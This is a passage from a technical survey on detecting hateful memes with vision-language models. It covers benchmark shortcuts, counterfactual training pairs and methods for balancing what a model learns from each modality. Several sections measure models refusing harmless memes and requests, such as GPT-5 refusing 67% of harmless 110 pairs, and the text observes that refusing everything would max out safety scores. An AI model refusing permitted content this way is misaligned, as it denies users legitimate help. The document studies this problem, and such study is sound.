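Some or all of the 72 "text" refusals could therefore have been triggered by the picture and text together rather than the text alone. Pictures in Hateful Memes also have the meme's words printed on them, so the picture-only request did not remove the text. Each picture got only one follow-up request, so ordinary variation between responses could explain some of the difference. A better test would send the text alone, the picture without its words, and the full meme, each several times and with the same instructions.

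The study's accuracy figures have a separate problem. Selvanayagam and Kurti say these cover the 343 memes that the model did not refuse, but the four cells of their table of right and wrong answers add up to 487, which includes the 144 refusals. They state in an appendix that they counted every refusal as "hateful". The model itself therefore seems to have labelled only 73 of the 217 memes in the table's "hateful" column as hateful. The table cannot show how often the model wrongly flagged harmless memes when it did answer.

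GPT-5's refusals on H-VLI are better evidence, because Sun and colleagues counted them by code. The counts come from the six-class task, and the percentages below are approximate because the totals leave out six test pairs.

| Code | Hateful part | Is the pair hateful? | Refused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Neither | No | 1 of 361 | 0.3% |
| 001 | Neither | Yes | 34 of 99 | 34% |
| 010 | Image | No | 18 of 169 | 11% |
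| 011 | Image | Yes | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| 100 | Text | No | 46 of 119 | 39% |
| 101 | Text | Yes | 35 of 126 | 28% |
| 110 | Both | No | 44 of 66 | 67% |
| 111 | Both | Yes | 79 of 192 | 41% |

GPT-5 refused far more often when the text was hateful than when only the image was. A harmless overall meaning did not reduce refusals, and the model refused the harmless 110 pairs most often. Both patterns suggest that its refusals depend heavily on the image and text taken separately, especially the text.

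The 001 pairs fit that explanation less easily. Neither the image nor the text is hateful on its own, yet GPT-5 refused about a third of these pairs, compared with one in 361 of the 000 pairs. It may have been responding to the combined meaning. But the texts of 001 pairs are reworded stereotypes, so GPT-5 may instead have treated the text itself as objectionable where Qwen-Plus did not. Sending GPT-5 those texts without the pictures would help show which explanation is right.

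Refusals also depend on how the prompt frames the task. When Palaskar and colleagues changed the framing for Gemini 1.5, an older Google model, its refusal rate for borderline content fell from 62.4% to 10.4%, but its refusal rate for unsafe content also fell, from 90.8% to 53.9%. The new wording mostly made the model more permissive and did not make it much better at distinguishing borderline from unsafe content.

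### Results for newer models

None of these tests covers models released in the second half of 2026, so the scores above may understate what current models can do. The most recent results are for models released earlier that year, and they come from tests that focus less specifically on the combined meaning of image and text.

*Small Cues, Big Consequences* tested models from an April 2026 leaderboard on HarMeme. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 78.8% of the memes correctly (AUROC 77.8%), GPT-5.5 69.5% (60.7%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.4% (58.4%). The prompt allowed the models to answer only "0" or "1", which may have lowered their scores. HarMeme also includes memes that are harmful in their text or picture alone, so these scores do not show whether the models combined the two.

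GPT-5.5 did much better on MuPHI than on HarMeme, even though the harm in every harmful MuPHI meme depends on combining image and text. Judging HarMeme's memes requires knowledge of COVID-19 and politics, and of what its annotators counted as harmful. A low score there may therefore have little to do with how well the model reads image and text together.

Models also have trouble combining harmless parts when no text is involved. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested models on sets of pictures that are harmless one by one but harmful as a group. When the pictures were joined into one image, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 71.4% of the unsafe sets, Claude Opus 4.6 64.1% and GPT-5.4 58.5%. Each model correctly judged about 90% of the safe sets to be safe. A preference for text over images can't explain the missed sets, because they contained only pictures. Some errors on memes may likewise come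 from a general difficulty with implied meaning, which would remain even if a model gave text and image equal weight.

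## Can a controlled benchmark itself be solved from one modality?

A benchmark built to prevent one shortcut can contain another. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues audited five situational-safety benchmarks in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (November 2026). These benchmarks test whether a model notices that an ordinary request is dangerous in the pictured situation. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and unsafe if the food is spoiled. A correct judgment should require both the request and the image, but in all five benchmarks the images alone predicted the labels well.

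Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove the image shortcut by pairing each of 198 photographs with one harmful and one harmless request from MOSSBench, one of the five benchmarks. The photograph no longer predicted whether a request was harmful, but the text did. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on a model's internal activations while the model saw a plain grey image instead of the photograph. This probe reached an AUROC of 0.9645, slightly better than the 0.9390 of a probe trained with the real photographs. The grey-image probe did no worse on the 133 pairs without any of 80 words suggesting danger, so the phrasing of the requests revealed the labels.

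None of these benchmarks contains memes, but they use the same method as counterfactual pairs.

### How the images predicted the labels

Coarse colour statistics were enough to do well on three of the five benchmarks. A linear classifier using only these statistics reached an AUROC of 1.00 on MMSafeAware, 0.99 on VLGuard and 0.89 on the part of MOSSBench that Zhang and colleagues audited (only 76 images). It reached only 0.59 on the other two, VSCBench and MSSBench. But probes given a model's image features without the request scored 0.88 to 0.90 on new photographs. Zhang and colleagues compared probes with and without the request in 16 combinations of model, benchmark and network layer. Adding the request didn't improve the score in 12 of them, and the largest gain was 0.017.

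Whether this counts as a shortcut is debatable. VSCBench and MSSBench pair the same request with a safe and an unsafe photograph, so the photograph is meant to determine the label, and a probe that recognises railway tracks and cliff edges has learned something relevant. However, probes trained on one of these benchmarks scored only 0.48 to 0.67 on the other, which suggests that much of what they learned was specific to the pictures in the first.

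Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found a cruder cue in the chat part of MSSBench. Calling a photograph unsafe if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels gives the right label 82.3% of the time. The safe photographs came from COCO, a standard research collection, and the unsafe ones from the web. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat this rule, with 88.4%. Zhang and colleagues had found almost nothing in MSSBench with their colour test, so a good result on one such check doesn't show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts.

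A cue in the files doesn't prove that models use it. When Barrios and Barrios padded all images to the same size, the AUROC of the two best open models fell by at most 0.013. They also released 88 pairs matched for image size, on which the size rule scores 50% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 92%.

They found the opposite problem in HoliSafe, where the safe and unsafe cases in a pair share one image and differ only in their text. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.914 from the text alone, and seven of the 14 models distinguished safe from unsafe cases better without the image than with it.

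### Crossing both inputs

To block both shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues paired a safe scene and a hazardous scene each with two kinds of request, one to describe the scene and one to act in it. Only acting in the hazardous scene is unsafe, so each group of four cases has one unsafe case.

A text-only rule still scores about 0.83 on AUROC, or (1 + 1 + ½)/3, because it ranks the unsafe case above the two requests for a description and ties it with the same action in the safe scene. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted how often a probe ranked the unsafe case first in its group. A rule based on one modality can do this at most half the time. Probes on two vision-language models did it in 95.8% and 93.0% of groups.

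These results show that the models' activations contain information about both inputs, but not that the models combine them interactively. The labels follow a logical AND, as in the skunk example, and an additive model can fit that pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested this by encoding the image and the request separately and training a linear probe on the combined features. The probe ranked the unsafe case first in 93.0% and 85.9% of groups, so most of the signal needed no interaction inside the model. They used only eight templates for the description requests and did not test new wordings.

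### H-VLI: a text-only classifier does almost as well

Sun and colleagues trained several classifiers on H-VLI, their benchmark with three-label codes, and published separate results for each modality. The table compares the classifiers' scores on the yes-or-no task with those of two simple rules.

| Classifier or rule | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not hateful" | 50 | 100 | 40 | 61 |
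| Hateful if the text is hateful | 94 | 59 | 0 | 72 |
| BERT, text only | 73.3 | 85.5 | 39.6 | 71.5 |
| ViT, image only | 48.9 | 61.9 | 55.6 | 53.1 |
| BERT and ViT together | 75.8 | 84.8 | 38.5 | 72.7 |
| MMBT, early fusion | 74.4 | 88.6 | 36.7 | 72.5 |

Adding the image to BERT raised accuracy by 1.2 points, or 14 of the 1,178 test pairs. Every Normal pair is harmless, so a program that never flags anything would score 100% on Normal, compared with BERT's 85.5%.

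BERT's overall accuracy and its recall of 68.8% imply that it correctly passed 524 of the 716 harmless pairs. It passed 247 of the 289 Normal pairs (85%), which leaves 277 of the other 427 (65%). Those 427 are 66 pairs of type 110 and 361 of type 000, in which neither the text nor the image is hateful. Even if BERT got every 110 pair wrong, it passed at most about 77% of the 000 pairs. It was therefore better at passing Normal pairs, which contain something hateful, than pairs that contain nothing hateful.

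This result would make more sense if BERT had learned where the text came from than if it were judging how hateful the text was. Many of the 000 texts are real tweets collected with hateful keywords, while models generated much of the text for Normal pairs, often as criticism of hate or from a victim's point of view. BERT could learn to associate that style with harmless pairs. Sun and colleagues didn't test this explanation, which is inferred from the published scores. They separated training and test pairs by image source and topic, but that doesn't remove a writing style found in both sets.

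H-VLI is still far from solved by text alone, since BERT's 71.5% is well below the 81.9% that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached without training on the benchmark. The small gain from adding the image may reflect weak classifiers rather than a flaw in the data. Running Gemini 2.5 Pro on only the texts would help distinguish these explanations.

### MuPHI: harmless texts written by a model

In MuPHI, as in the pairs that the grey-image probe solved, both memes in a pair have the same picture and only the text changes. If a share q of a benchmark's pairs change the text and the rest change the picture, a text-only classifier can reach at most (1 + q)/2 accuracy. That limit is 75% if the changes are evenly divided, 95% if nine in ten change the text, and 100% for MuPHI.

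Whether a classifier can get near that limit depends on how different the texts are. Saha and colleagues took the harmful captions from an earlier dataset and had Qwen2.5-VL-72B write most of the harmless ones. Their prompt described the model as a "positive and ethical phrase generator" and asked for phrases of fewer than eight words. If the scene contained something dangerous or illegal, the phrase had to condemn it or present it responsibly. Annotators then chose among the suggestions. A text-only classifier could therefore learn to label encouraging or disapproving phrases as harmless.

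The images may also contain a cue. Before using Qwen, Saha and colleagues had GPT-Image-1 replace the text in some of the harmful images to make harmless versions. If they kept those versions, traces of GPT-Image-1 would appear only in harmless memes.

Saha and colleagues' main results include no text-only score, so they don't show whether these possible shortcuts work. Three systems trained on MuPHI reached a macro-F1 of about 90 on its test set but did much worse on other datasets. A shortcut in the wording would produce that pattern, but so would learning MuPHI's topics. Shortcuts are less of a concern in the results for models that weren't trained on MuPHI, since those models can't have learned what its harmless phrases have in common.

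Saha and colleagues chose the test set's 96 memes at random, so one meme in a pair may be in the test set and the other in the training data. A model that has memorised the picture would then tend to give the wrong answer, because the two memes have opposite labels. When Zhang and colleagues split their same-photograph pairs between training and test, probes that had memorised the photographs fell to an AUROC of 0.11 to 0.29, far below chance.

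If a picture always has the same label, splitting related items across parts of the data has the opposite effect and can raise a probe's score. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the items in MSSBench by request, 58.5% of them shared a photograph with an item in another part of the data. One of their probes detected 88.0% of unsafe cases under that split, but 29.9% when they kept each photograph in one part.

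### Removing what the text can solve

Another approach is to delete the items that a text-only model gets right. Mullick and colleagues tried this on MIntRec-1 and MIntRec2.0, the two intent-detection datasets on which the text-only Mistral-7B had beaten multimodal systems. They fine-tuned the text models but only prompted the larger multimodal ones, so the comparison with those was not entirely fair.

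Researchers used three models to find items in MIntRec-1 and MIntRec2.0 that could be solved from text alone: BERT, Llama-2-7B, and the small multimodal model SDIF with its audio and video inputs blanked out. Each model classified items it had not trained on, and they removed an item if at least two of the three got it right. They also dropped categories that had too few items left, such as thanks and apologies. This cut MIntRec-1 from 2,224 items to 505 and MIntRec2.0 from 9,304 to 4,192.

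| Accuracy on MIntRec-1 | Original data | Random subset of the same size | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, text only | 70.8 | 67.6 | 16.7 |
| Mistral-7B, text only | 82.9 | 72.2 | 32.4 |
| SDIF, text, sound and video | 72.8 | 59.4 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 60.4 | 73.1 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4o, text and video frames | 59.5 | 63.0 | 52.9 |

The random subset shows that having less data doesn't explain most of the drop. But BERT and SDIF were bound to do badly, since the researchers kept the items that these models, or closely related ones, had got wrong. GPT-4o's results are better evidence because it wasn't used to select the items. Adding video frames did not help it on the original data but raised its accuracy by eight points on the items that were kept, although that result comes from only 108 test items.

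Deleting items also concentrates labelling errors, because models usually disagree with a wrong label. If 5% of the original 2,224 labels were wrong and the filter kept all of those items, they would make up 22% of the remaining 505. Not every item that can be solved from text alone is flawed. "Thank you" usually expresses thanks, and a dataset without such items no longer represents ordinary speech.

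### Wrong labels break pairs

A wrong label lowers a perfect classifier's score more in a paired test than in an ordinary one. If one label in a pair is wrong, the two memes belong to the same class, so a perfect classifier gives them the same answer and fails the pair. If a share e of labels is wrong, independently of one another, a perfect classifier has an accuracy of 1 − e but a correct flip rate of (1 − e)². With 10% of labels wrong, its accuracy is 90% and its correct flip rate is 81%.

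The number of wrong labels in Hateful Memes is uncertain. Kiela and colleagues had an expert check every meme in the original validation and test sets, but they don't describe a complete check of the training set. Trained annotators disagreed with about 15% of the test labels, but this isn't an estimate of the error rate because it also includes debatable labels and the annotators' own mistakes.

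*VModA* (2025), a paper on image moderation, reports a much higher figure. In a manual check of 489 memes from the competition's "unseen" data, checkers judged 356 of the original labels (73%) incorrect. This can't be taken as the error rate for the whole set, because the 489 memes were probably not a random sample. Only 22% of them were labeled "hateful", compared with more than a third of the competition's final test set. The checkers may also have applied a different definition of "hateful".

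Relabelling a dataset under a different definition can change many of its labels. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025) describes MemeMind, a collection of 43,223 memes for which annotators relabelled five existing datasets under one set of rules. They changed between 2.26% and 36.54% of the labels in each dataset, which the paper attributes mainly to the datasets' differing definitions. A relabelled pair may therefore no longer have opposite labels, even if the original annotators made no mistake. Anyone who relabels a paired dataset has to check the pairs again and discard any whose memes now share a label.

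### A test procedure

The following steps would catch most of these problems. The order matters because an early failure can make later scores meaningless.

1. Train text-only and image-only classifiers on the finished benchmark, and a third that sees only file properties such as image size. Report their scores for each subset, next to the score for always giving the same answer. On H-VLI, this would show at once that a high score on Normal can come from never flagging anything.

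2. Put all related memes in the same part of the data, either training or test. A hateful meme belongs with its confounders and with any other meme that has the same picture or text. Then repeat the first step. Validation sets need the same care. Lippe and colleagues note that the second validation set of Hateful Memes reuses memes from the first and adds 140 new confounders, so it is not a fresh test for a model tuned on the first.

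3. Change the text in half of the pairs and the picture in the other half, with equal care. Aggarwal and colleagues replaced pictures by hand but used a program to change the texts, so their two sets differ in the quality of the editing as well as in the modality. Complete sets of four memes in an XOR pattern are better still, since they also rule out additive models.

4. Add rewrites that leave the label unchanged. The editor or model that wrote the harmless texts should also reword some hateful ones without changing their meaning. "You smell wonderful today" is still an insult over a skunk. If a classifier changes its answer on 60% of the real pairs and on 40% of these rewrites, much of its apparent sensitivity to meaning may be a reaction to the editing. New pictures need the same control, for example a different photograph of a skunk from the source that supplied the roses.

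5. Score both memes in each pair together, and also record which one the model rates as more hateful. Barrios and Barrios found that one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, rated the unsafe scene as riskier in 88.0% of MSSBench chat pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%. The correct flip rate alone would make such a model look far less responsive to the picture than it is.

6. Calculate the false-positive rate for each group on harmless memes that mention or show it. Pairs don't remove every identity cue. If MuPHI's harmful captions name a group and the harmless phrases never do, the name still predicts the label, even though the picture appears with both.

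7. Test the same classifier, without further training, on a second dataset that other people built under the same definition of hate. If the definitions differ, relabel a sample of the second dataset first.

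## Does adding counterfactual training examples help?

Developers can also train a classifier on the kind of pairs that testers use to expose shortcuts. The skunk meme and its version with roses, for example, have the same text but opposite labels. If both are in the training set, a text-only model's average loss on the pair can't fall below 0.69, the loss of an untrained model.

The gradients in late fusion show why this should help the image encoder. Let p_1 be the predicted probability for the skunk meme and p_2 the one for the roses. The text encoder gets the same input both times, so its gradient over the pair is

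(p_1 + p_2 − 1) · ∂z_T/∂θ_T

If the model gives both memes a probability of 0.5, its errors are −0.5 on the skunk and +0.5 on the roses. These errors cancel in the text encoder's gradient because the text is the same, but they generally don't cancel in the image encoder's gradient because the pictures differ. On this pair, the text encoder therefore can't reduce the loss first and leave the image encoder with little to learn from.

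### Which memes to add

The benefit of counterfactual examples depends on whether they change the meme's text or its image. In a toy training set of 100 hateful and 100 harmless memes, a certain word appears in 80 of the hateful memes and 20 of the harmless ones. A certain object appears in the images with the same counts. Suppose replacement text or images that make a meme harmless never contain the word or object, respectively, while those that make a meme hateful always do.

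| Training set | Hateful memes | Share hateful with / without the word | Share hateful with / without the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 of 200 | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% |
| Plus a harmless text over each hateful meme's picture | 100 of 300 | 80% / 10% | 44% / 17% |
| Plus a harmless picture under each hateful meme's text | 100 of 300 | 44% / 17% | 80% / 10% |
| Plus both | 100 of 400 | 44% / 9% | 44% / 9% |
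| Plus both, and the reverse edits to each harmless meme | 300 of 600 | 67% / 33% | 67% / 33% |

Adding only harmless texts weakens the object as a cue but strengthens the word. The word multiplied the odds of hate by 16 before the addition and by 36 after it, because the 100 new memes are all harmless and all lack the word. If a classifier already relies too much on text, this one-sided augmentation can increase that reliance. Changing both the text and the image, in both directions, reduces the factor to 4 for each cue.

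The Hateful Memes training set may contain somewhat more text confounders than image confounders. Lippe and colleagues count 1,300 multimodal hateful memes and 3,200 benign confounders in it. One image confounder and one text confounder per multimodal meme would account for 2,600 of these. The other 600 are probably text confounders for memes with openly hateful text, since a new picture can't make such memes harmless.

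### Repeating the confounders a dataset already has

The simplest way to use counterfactual examples is to show existing ones more often. Lippe and colleagues made image confounders three times as likely to appear in a training batch, to correct UNITER's weakness on them. Their comparison on the 500 validation memes doesn't support their claim that this technique was effective.

| UNITER version | AUROC, validation | AUROC, first test set |
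|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.04 | 74.73 |
| Ten-fold ensemble | 79.81 | – |
| Ensemble, confounders repeated | 79.64 | – |
| Ensemble, confounders repeated, hateful memes weighted more | 80.01 | 78.60 |

Repeating the confounders lowered the ensemble's AUROC by a negligible 0.17 points. The test score rose by almost four points, but that gain also includes the effects of the ensemble and the extra weight on hateful memes. Lippe and colleagues reported only overall AUROC on one dataset, without separate scores on pairs, so the repetition could have improved results on the confounders without changing the overall score much.

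Repeating examples adds no new combinations of text and picture, and a large network can memorise the few it is given. Both memes in a pair also have to be repeated equally often. If the harmless one appears three times as often as the hateful one, the sentence they share is harmless in three of every four appearances, and the text predicts the label again.

### Generated counterparts

*A Context-Aware Contrastive Learning Framework for Hateful Meme Detection and Segmentation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced HateSieve, which gives each meme a harmless and a hateful counterpart. To make the harmless one, software erases the text from the picture, a vision-language model writes a positive caption for what remains, and an image generator draws a new picture from the caption. To find the hateful one, the system searches the hateful posts in MMHS150K, the Twitter collection, for the most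 similar picture.

HateSieve also combines original texts and pictures with new ones. But it reuses an original text or picture in a hateful counterpart only if a filter flagged it as offensive by itself, and in a harmless counterpart only if the filter passed it. A model could therefore tell many of the hateful counterparts from the harmless ones by judging the text and picture separately. The method adds few clear examples of a harmless text and a harmless picture that together make a hateful meme.

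After pretraining on these counterparts and fine-tuning on Hateful Memes, the classifier reached 73.5% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 71.6 on the competition's final test set. Pretraining on more of the generated data improved the results. Su and colleagues did not test counterfactual pairs.

The model fine-tuned on Hateful Memes had a macro-F1 of 69.3 on Harm-C, compared with 83.1 for the version fine-tuned on Harm-C. The Harm-C version scored 63.8 on Hateful Memes, but that isn't a clean transfer test because pretraining had already used the Hateful Memes training set and its labels. The paper reports no transfer scores without the generated memes, so their effect on transfer is unknown.

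### The 2,479 harmless variants

Singh and colleagues generated only harmless memes, because they did not want to create more hateful material. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A vision-language model, InternLM-XComposer-2.5, describes a hateful meme's picture without mentioning the words on it.
2. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B, judges the caption and the description separately. The pipeline keeps the meme only if the caption is hateful and the description is not.
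3. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the caption so that it is neutral or positive but still mentions the targeted group.
4. Gemini 2.0 Flash draws a new meme from the description and the new caption.

The second step is meant to exclude memes that are hateful only when image and text are combined. It probably let many of them through, because Lippe and colleagues count only 1,750 unimodal hateful memes in the training set, about 700 fewer than the number of variants. Qwen seems to have labeled many captions hateful that the dataset's makers had made harmless with a new picture.

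Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned the last two layers of seven models with and without the variants, and tested them on the two Hateful Memes test sets combined. The table shows accuracy and weighted F1, the average of each class's F1 score weighted by class size.

| Model | Input | Accuracy, before → after | Weighted F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | text | 58.5 → 58.4 | 55.0 → 58.5 |
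| BERT | text | 59.1 → 58.2 | 55.5 → 58.0 |
| RoBERTa | text | 58.9 → 57.1 | 47.2 → 52.5 |
| ViT | image | 56.6 → 58.6 | 53.3 → 53.6 |
| BEiT | image | 57.9 → 58.6 | 53.4 → 55.4 |
| DeiT | image | 56.0 → 57.7 | 52.6 → 52.0 |
| CLIP | both | 58.3 → 58.6 | 47.7 → 51.8 |
| Always "not hateful" | none | 59.0 | 43.8 |

The last row, calculated from Lippe and colleagues' counts, shows that none of the classifiers, whether trained with the variants or not, was clearly more accurate than a program that never flags anything. CLIP gained 4.1 points of F1, which Singh and colleagues take as evidence that the augmentation also works for models that receive both text and image. But RoBERTa, which receives only text, gained 5.4 points, so the gains don't show that any model learned to combine text and image.

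A change in class balance could explain much of the improvement. The variants made the training data more unbalanced, and Singh and colleagues corrected this by downsampling. A classifier trained on more balanced data flags more memes, which can raise weighted F1 while accuracy stays the same. To rule this out, they would need to compare the extended data with original data downsampled to the same balance. They did not test counterfactual pairs or a second dataset.

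### The same request with different pictures

The largest set of same-text training pairs comes from *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which trained vision-language models to answer requests safely, not to classify memes. Its dataset has 53,101 requests with pictures, including 10,115 pairs in which the same request is safe with one picture and unsafe with the other.

Qwen3-VL-235B wrote requests that revealed no danger by themselves, and an image editor changed one picture in each pair. Some edits made an unsafe picture safe and others did the reverse, so an edited picture could have either label. Three models then voted on every label. As a check, another model rated the requests from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). The ratings averaged 3.84 without pictures, 4.26 with the safe pictures and 2.51 with the unsafe ones, so the difference within pairs came from the pictures.

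The researchers first fine-tuned each model on 20,000 good answers. They then trained it to prefer a better answer over a worse one, and to give an answer a higher probability with its own picture than with the other picture in the pair. The table gives the average share of harmless answers on eight benchmarks of unsafe requests. The third column shows the best result from training the same fine-tuned model on one of four other preference datasets.

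| Model | Before training | Best other dataset | ContraSafe-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.5 | 95.5 | 96.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80.8 | 96.1 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.0 | 95.3 | 96.4 |

Other preference data came within 1.5 points, so most of the improvement doesn't require picture pairs. A model could score 100 on these benchmarks by refusing everything, so how often it refuses harmless requests matters as much as its score. After training on the full dataset, Qwen2-VL-7B refused 6.3% of harmless requests.

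Wu and colleagues provide better evidence that the pairs help. When they trained Qwen2-VL-7B without them, its trade-off between safety and unnecessary refusals was worse. This change also removed the part of the training objective that compares pictures, but a second experiment kept that part and replaced the contrasting picture with a crop of the original. The trade-off was still worse than with the real pairs. The pairs therefore seem to help partly because the contrasting picture changes the correct answer.

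These tests use benchmarks built by other researchers, so they cover more than the training distribution. None of the reported scores measures how often a model gets both halves of a pair right. SingGuard-8B, one of the models that voted on the training labels, also judged the answers, which could favour models trained on labels it helped choose. Because both halves of a pair share the same text, a model could also get them right from the picture alone.

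### Editing traces and the wrong lesson

Traces left by editing can cancel the benefit of counterfactual examples, just as they can make a test set unreliable. In the toy set, adding harmless texts reduced the hateful share among memes with the object from 80% to 44%. If an image generator redrew all the added pictures, a classifier could learn to recognise the generator's style and label those memes harmless. Among the remaining memes with the object, 80% would still be hateful, so the classifier could keep relying on the object. Singh and colleagues' data have this risk because Gemini drew every variant and all of them are harmless. Editing in both directions, from hateful to harmless and the reverse, as in ContraSafe-VL, reduces the risk if the two directions are about equally common.

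Edited text can also teach a classifier the wrong cue. In text-only hate detection, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) notes that training on minimally edited examples can improve results on new data but tends to make classifiers rely more on identity terms. For hate speech, one of the classifiers trained this way had the highest false-positive rate in the comparison. Classifiers can learn to rely on identity terms if an edit makes a sentence harmless by removing a group's name. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini guard against this by telling it to keep the group in the new caption. But they also ask for a neutral or positive tone, which a classifier could learn instead of the meaning.

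Automatic edits can easily become one-sided, as the MemeCF dataset in *Small Cues, Big Consequences* shows. GPT-5.5 described the smallest change that would flip each meme's label. In one case, a joke about ripping up a study guide becomes harmful when "Quran" replaces "study guide". Of the 3,289 edits in the hate subset, 2,783 change only the text, 377 only the picture and 129 both. If someone turned them all into memes and trained on the resulting pairs, a text-only model could fit up to 94% of the labels and an image-only model up to 58%. The paper doesn't train its classifiers on these edits, so its results don't show whether doing so would help.

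Counterfactual examples that change the text and picture together don't solve the problem of unimodal shortcuts. *Target-oriented Multimodal Sentiment Classification with Counterfactual-enhanced Debiasing* (2025) rewrites a post to reverse its sentiment and then edits the picture to match, so either part alone still predicts the new label. The method also creates examples that change words but keep the sentiment. These are more useful here because they show the model that edited text doesn't always mean a new label.

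Human editors can avoid some of these faults, but they are slow. Kiela and colleagues reported that their whole process took 27 minutes per meme, and at that rate 2,479 memes would take about 1,100 hours. Automatic editing is faster, but some commercial models may refuse to work with harmful material, so Wu and colleagues used open models.

Researchers can avoid creating new hateful material without using one-sided data, because image confounders are harmless too. To measure the effect directly, they could train separate versions of the same classifier, adding an equal number of text confounders, image confounders, a mixture of both, or unrelated harmless memes, and compare the versions' correct flip rates on human-edited pairs. None of the meme studies above made this comparison.

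## Do changes to the training objective help?

Developers can also keep the same training memes and change how a classifier learns from them. Some methods balance how fast the model learns from each modality, and some give less weight to examples it can classify from the text alone. Others discourage the model from ignoring an input, or push apart its representations of similar memes with opposite labels. Most of the evidence comes from video, sound and visual question answering, and gains there may not carry over to memes.

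### Balancing the speed of learning

Wang and colleagues designed gradient blending for networks whose modalities overfit at different speeds. It adds a separate classifier for each modality to the joint one and trains on a weighted sum of their losses. With text and images, the sum would be

L = w_T L_T + w_V L_V + w_J L_J

where J stands for the joint classifier. For each classifier k, let G_k be the fall in validation loss over a stretch of training, and O_k the growth in the gap between validation and training loss. O_k/G_k is the overfitting-to-generalisation ratio. The weights that minimise its expected square for the combined update are

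w_k ∝ G_k / O_k²

and they add up to 1. Suppose G is 0.2 for text, 0.1 for images and 0.2 for the joint classifier, while O is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The weights are then 0.73, 0.09 and 0.18. The formula assumes that the classifiers' overfitting is uncorrelated.

To estimate G and O, Wang and colleagues held out part of the training data and trained each classifier separately. On the Kinetics videos, accuracy with frames and sound had been 71.4%, below the 72.6% for frames alone. Fixed weights raised it to 74.7%, and recalculating the weights every few epochs (passes through the training data) raised it to 75.8%. The choice of weights mattered, since equal weights gave only 70.8%.

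Gradient blending does not aim for equal use of the modalities, and on Kinetics it gave the sound classifier a weight of only 0.014. This could be a problem for memes, because a text shortcut also works on held-out memes from the same collection. The method would count that as generalisation and might give the text classifier a large weight.

Peng and colleagues instead slow down the stronger modality's encoder. Their method, on-the-fly gradient modulation, estimates the probability that each modality's part of the network gives to the correct label. For text and images, call these probabilities s_T and s_V. The discrepancy ratio compares their sums over a batch of training items:

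ρ_T = Σ s_T / Σ s_V

The method then multiplies the text encoder's update by a damping coefficient:

k_T = 1 − tanh(α ρ_T) if ρ_T > 1, and 1 otherwise

The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how strong the damping is. The same formulas apply to the image encoder with T and V swapped. The table shows one step for a batch of four memes, with α = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.001.

| | Text encoder | Image encoder |
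|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Discrepancy ratio | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Damping coefficient | 0.36 | 1 |
| Gradient for one parameter | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Size of the ordinary update | 0.0020 | 0.0005 |
| Size of the damped update | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |

Damping the text encoder's update does not enlarge the image encoder's update in the same step. The image encoder benefits later, because a slower text encoder leaves more of the shared error p − y to learn from. Damping therefore slows training as a whole, as *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) notes. With α = 0.5, the damping coefficient also drops abruptly from 1 to 0.54 as soon as the text encoder gets slightly ahead.

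Damping also reduces the random variation in the gradients. That variation can help a network generalise, so Peng and colleagues add random noise to compensate. The table gives accuracy in percent on three sets of video clips with sound. CREMA-D shows actors expressing emotions, Kinetics-Sounds shows human actions, and VGGSound covers everyday sounds.

| Training method | CREMA-D | Kinetics-Sounds | VGGSound |
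|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 51.7 | 59.8 | 49.1 |
| Gradient blending | 56.8 | 62.2 | – |
| Modulation without noise | 59.0 | 61.1 | – |
| Noise without modulation | 60.2 | – | 50.3 |
| Modulation with noise | 61.9 | 62.3 | 50.6 |

Noise alone produced most of the gain on CREMA-D and VGGSound, although it does not favour the weaker modality. The full method's gain is therefore weak evidence that better balance was the cause. The gain on CREMA-D also fell from 10.2 points to 4.9 when training used Adam, another common optimiser.

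More recent comparisons also favour balancing, but they often come from the developers of a new method. In *AIM* (2025), every balancing method beat ordinary joint training, and the paper's own method did best. Its method beat joint training by 13.85 points on CREMA-D but beat the next-best method by only 1.62. *Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2025) compared its method with 13 balancing methods on six datasets, none of them a meme dataset.

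Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *BalanceBenchmark*, argue that the field lacked fair comparisons, so they built a toolkit that runs the methods through one standard workflow and measures performance, imbalance and computing cost. A standard workflow does not guarantee that every method gets the same amount of tuning. The ordinary baseline needs tuning too, as the noise result shows, because a change unrelated to balance improved it by more than eight points on CREMA-D.

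### Discounting what the text already solves

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, developed a method for visual question answering that makes a model learn less from questions it could answer without the photograph. During training, they add a branch that sees only the question q. Its output h(q) goes through a sigmoid function σ, which gives each possible answer a number between 0 and 1. These numbers multiply the main model's scores f(v, q) before training calculates the loss:

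masked scores = f(v, q) × σ(h(q))

Suppose most bananas in the training photographs are yellow. In the paper's example, the main model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8 for a yellow banana. The mask raises this to 0.94, so the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06 and the model learns little from the example. For a green banana, the mask still shifts probability towards "yellow", and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. Cadene and colleagues remove the branch after training.

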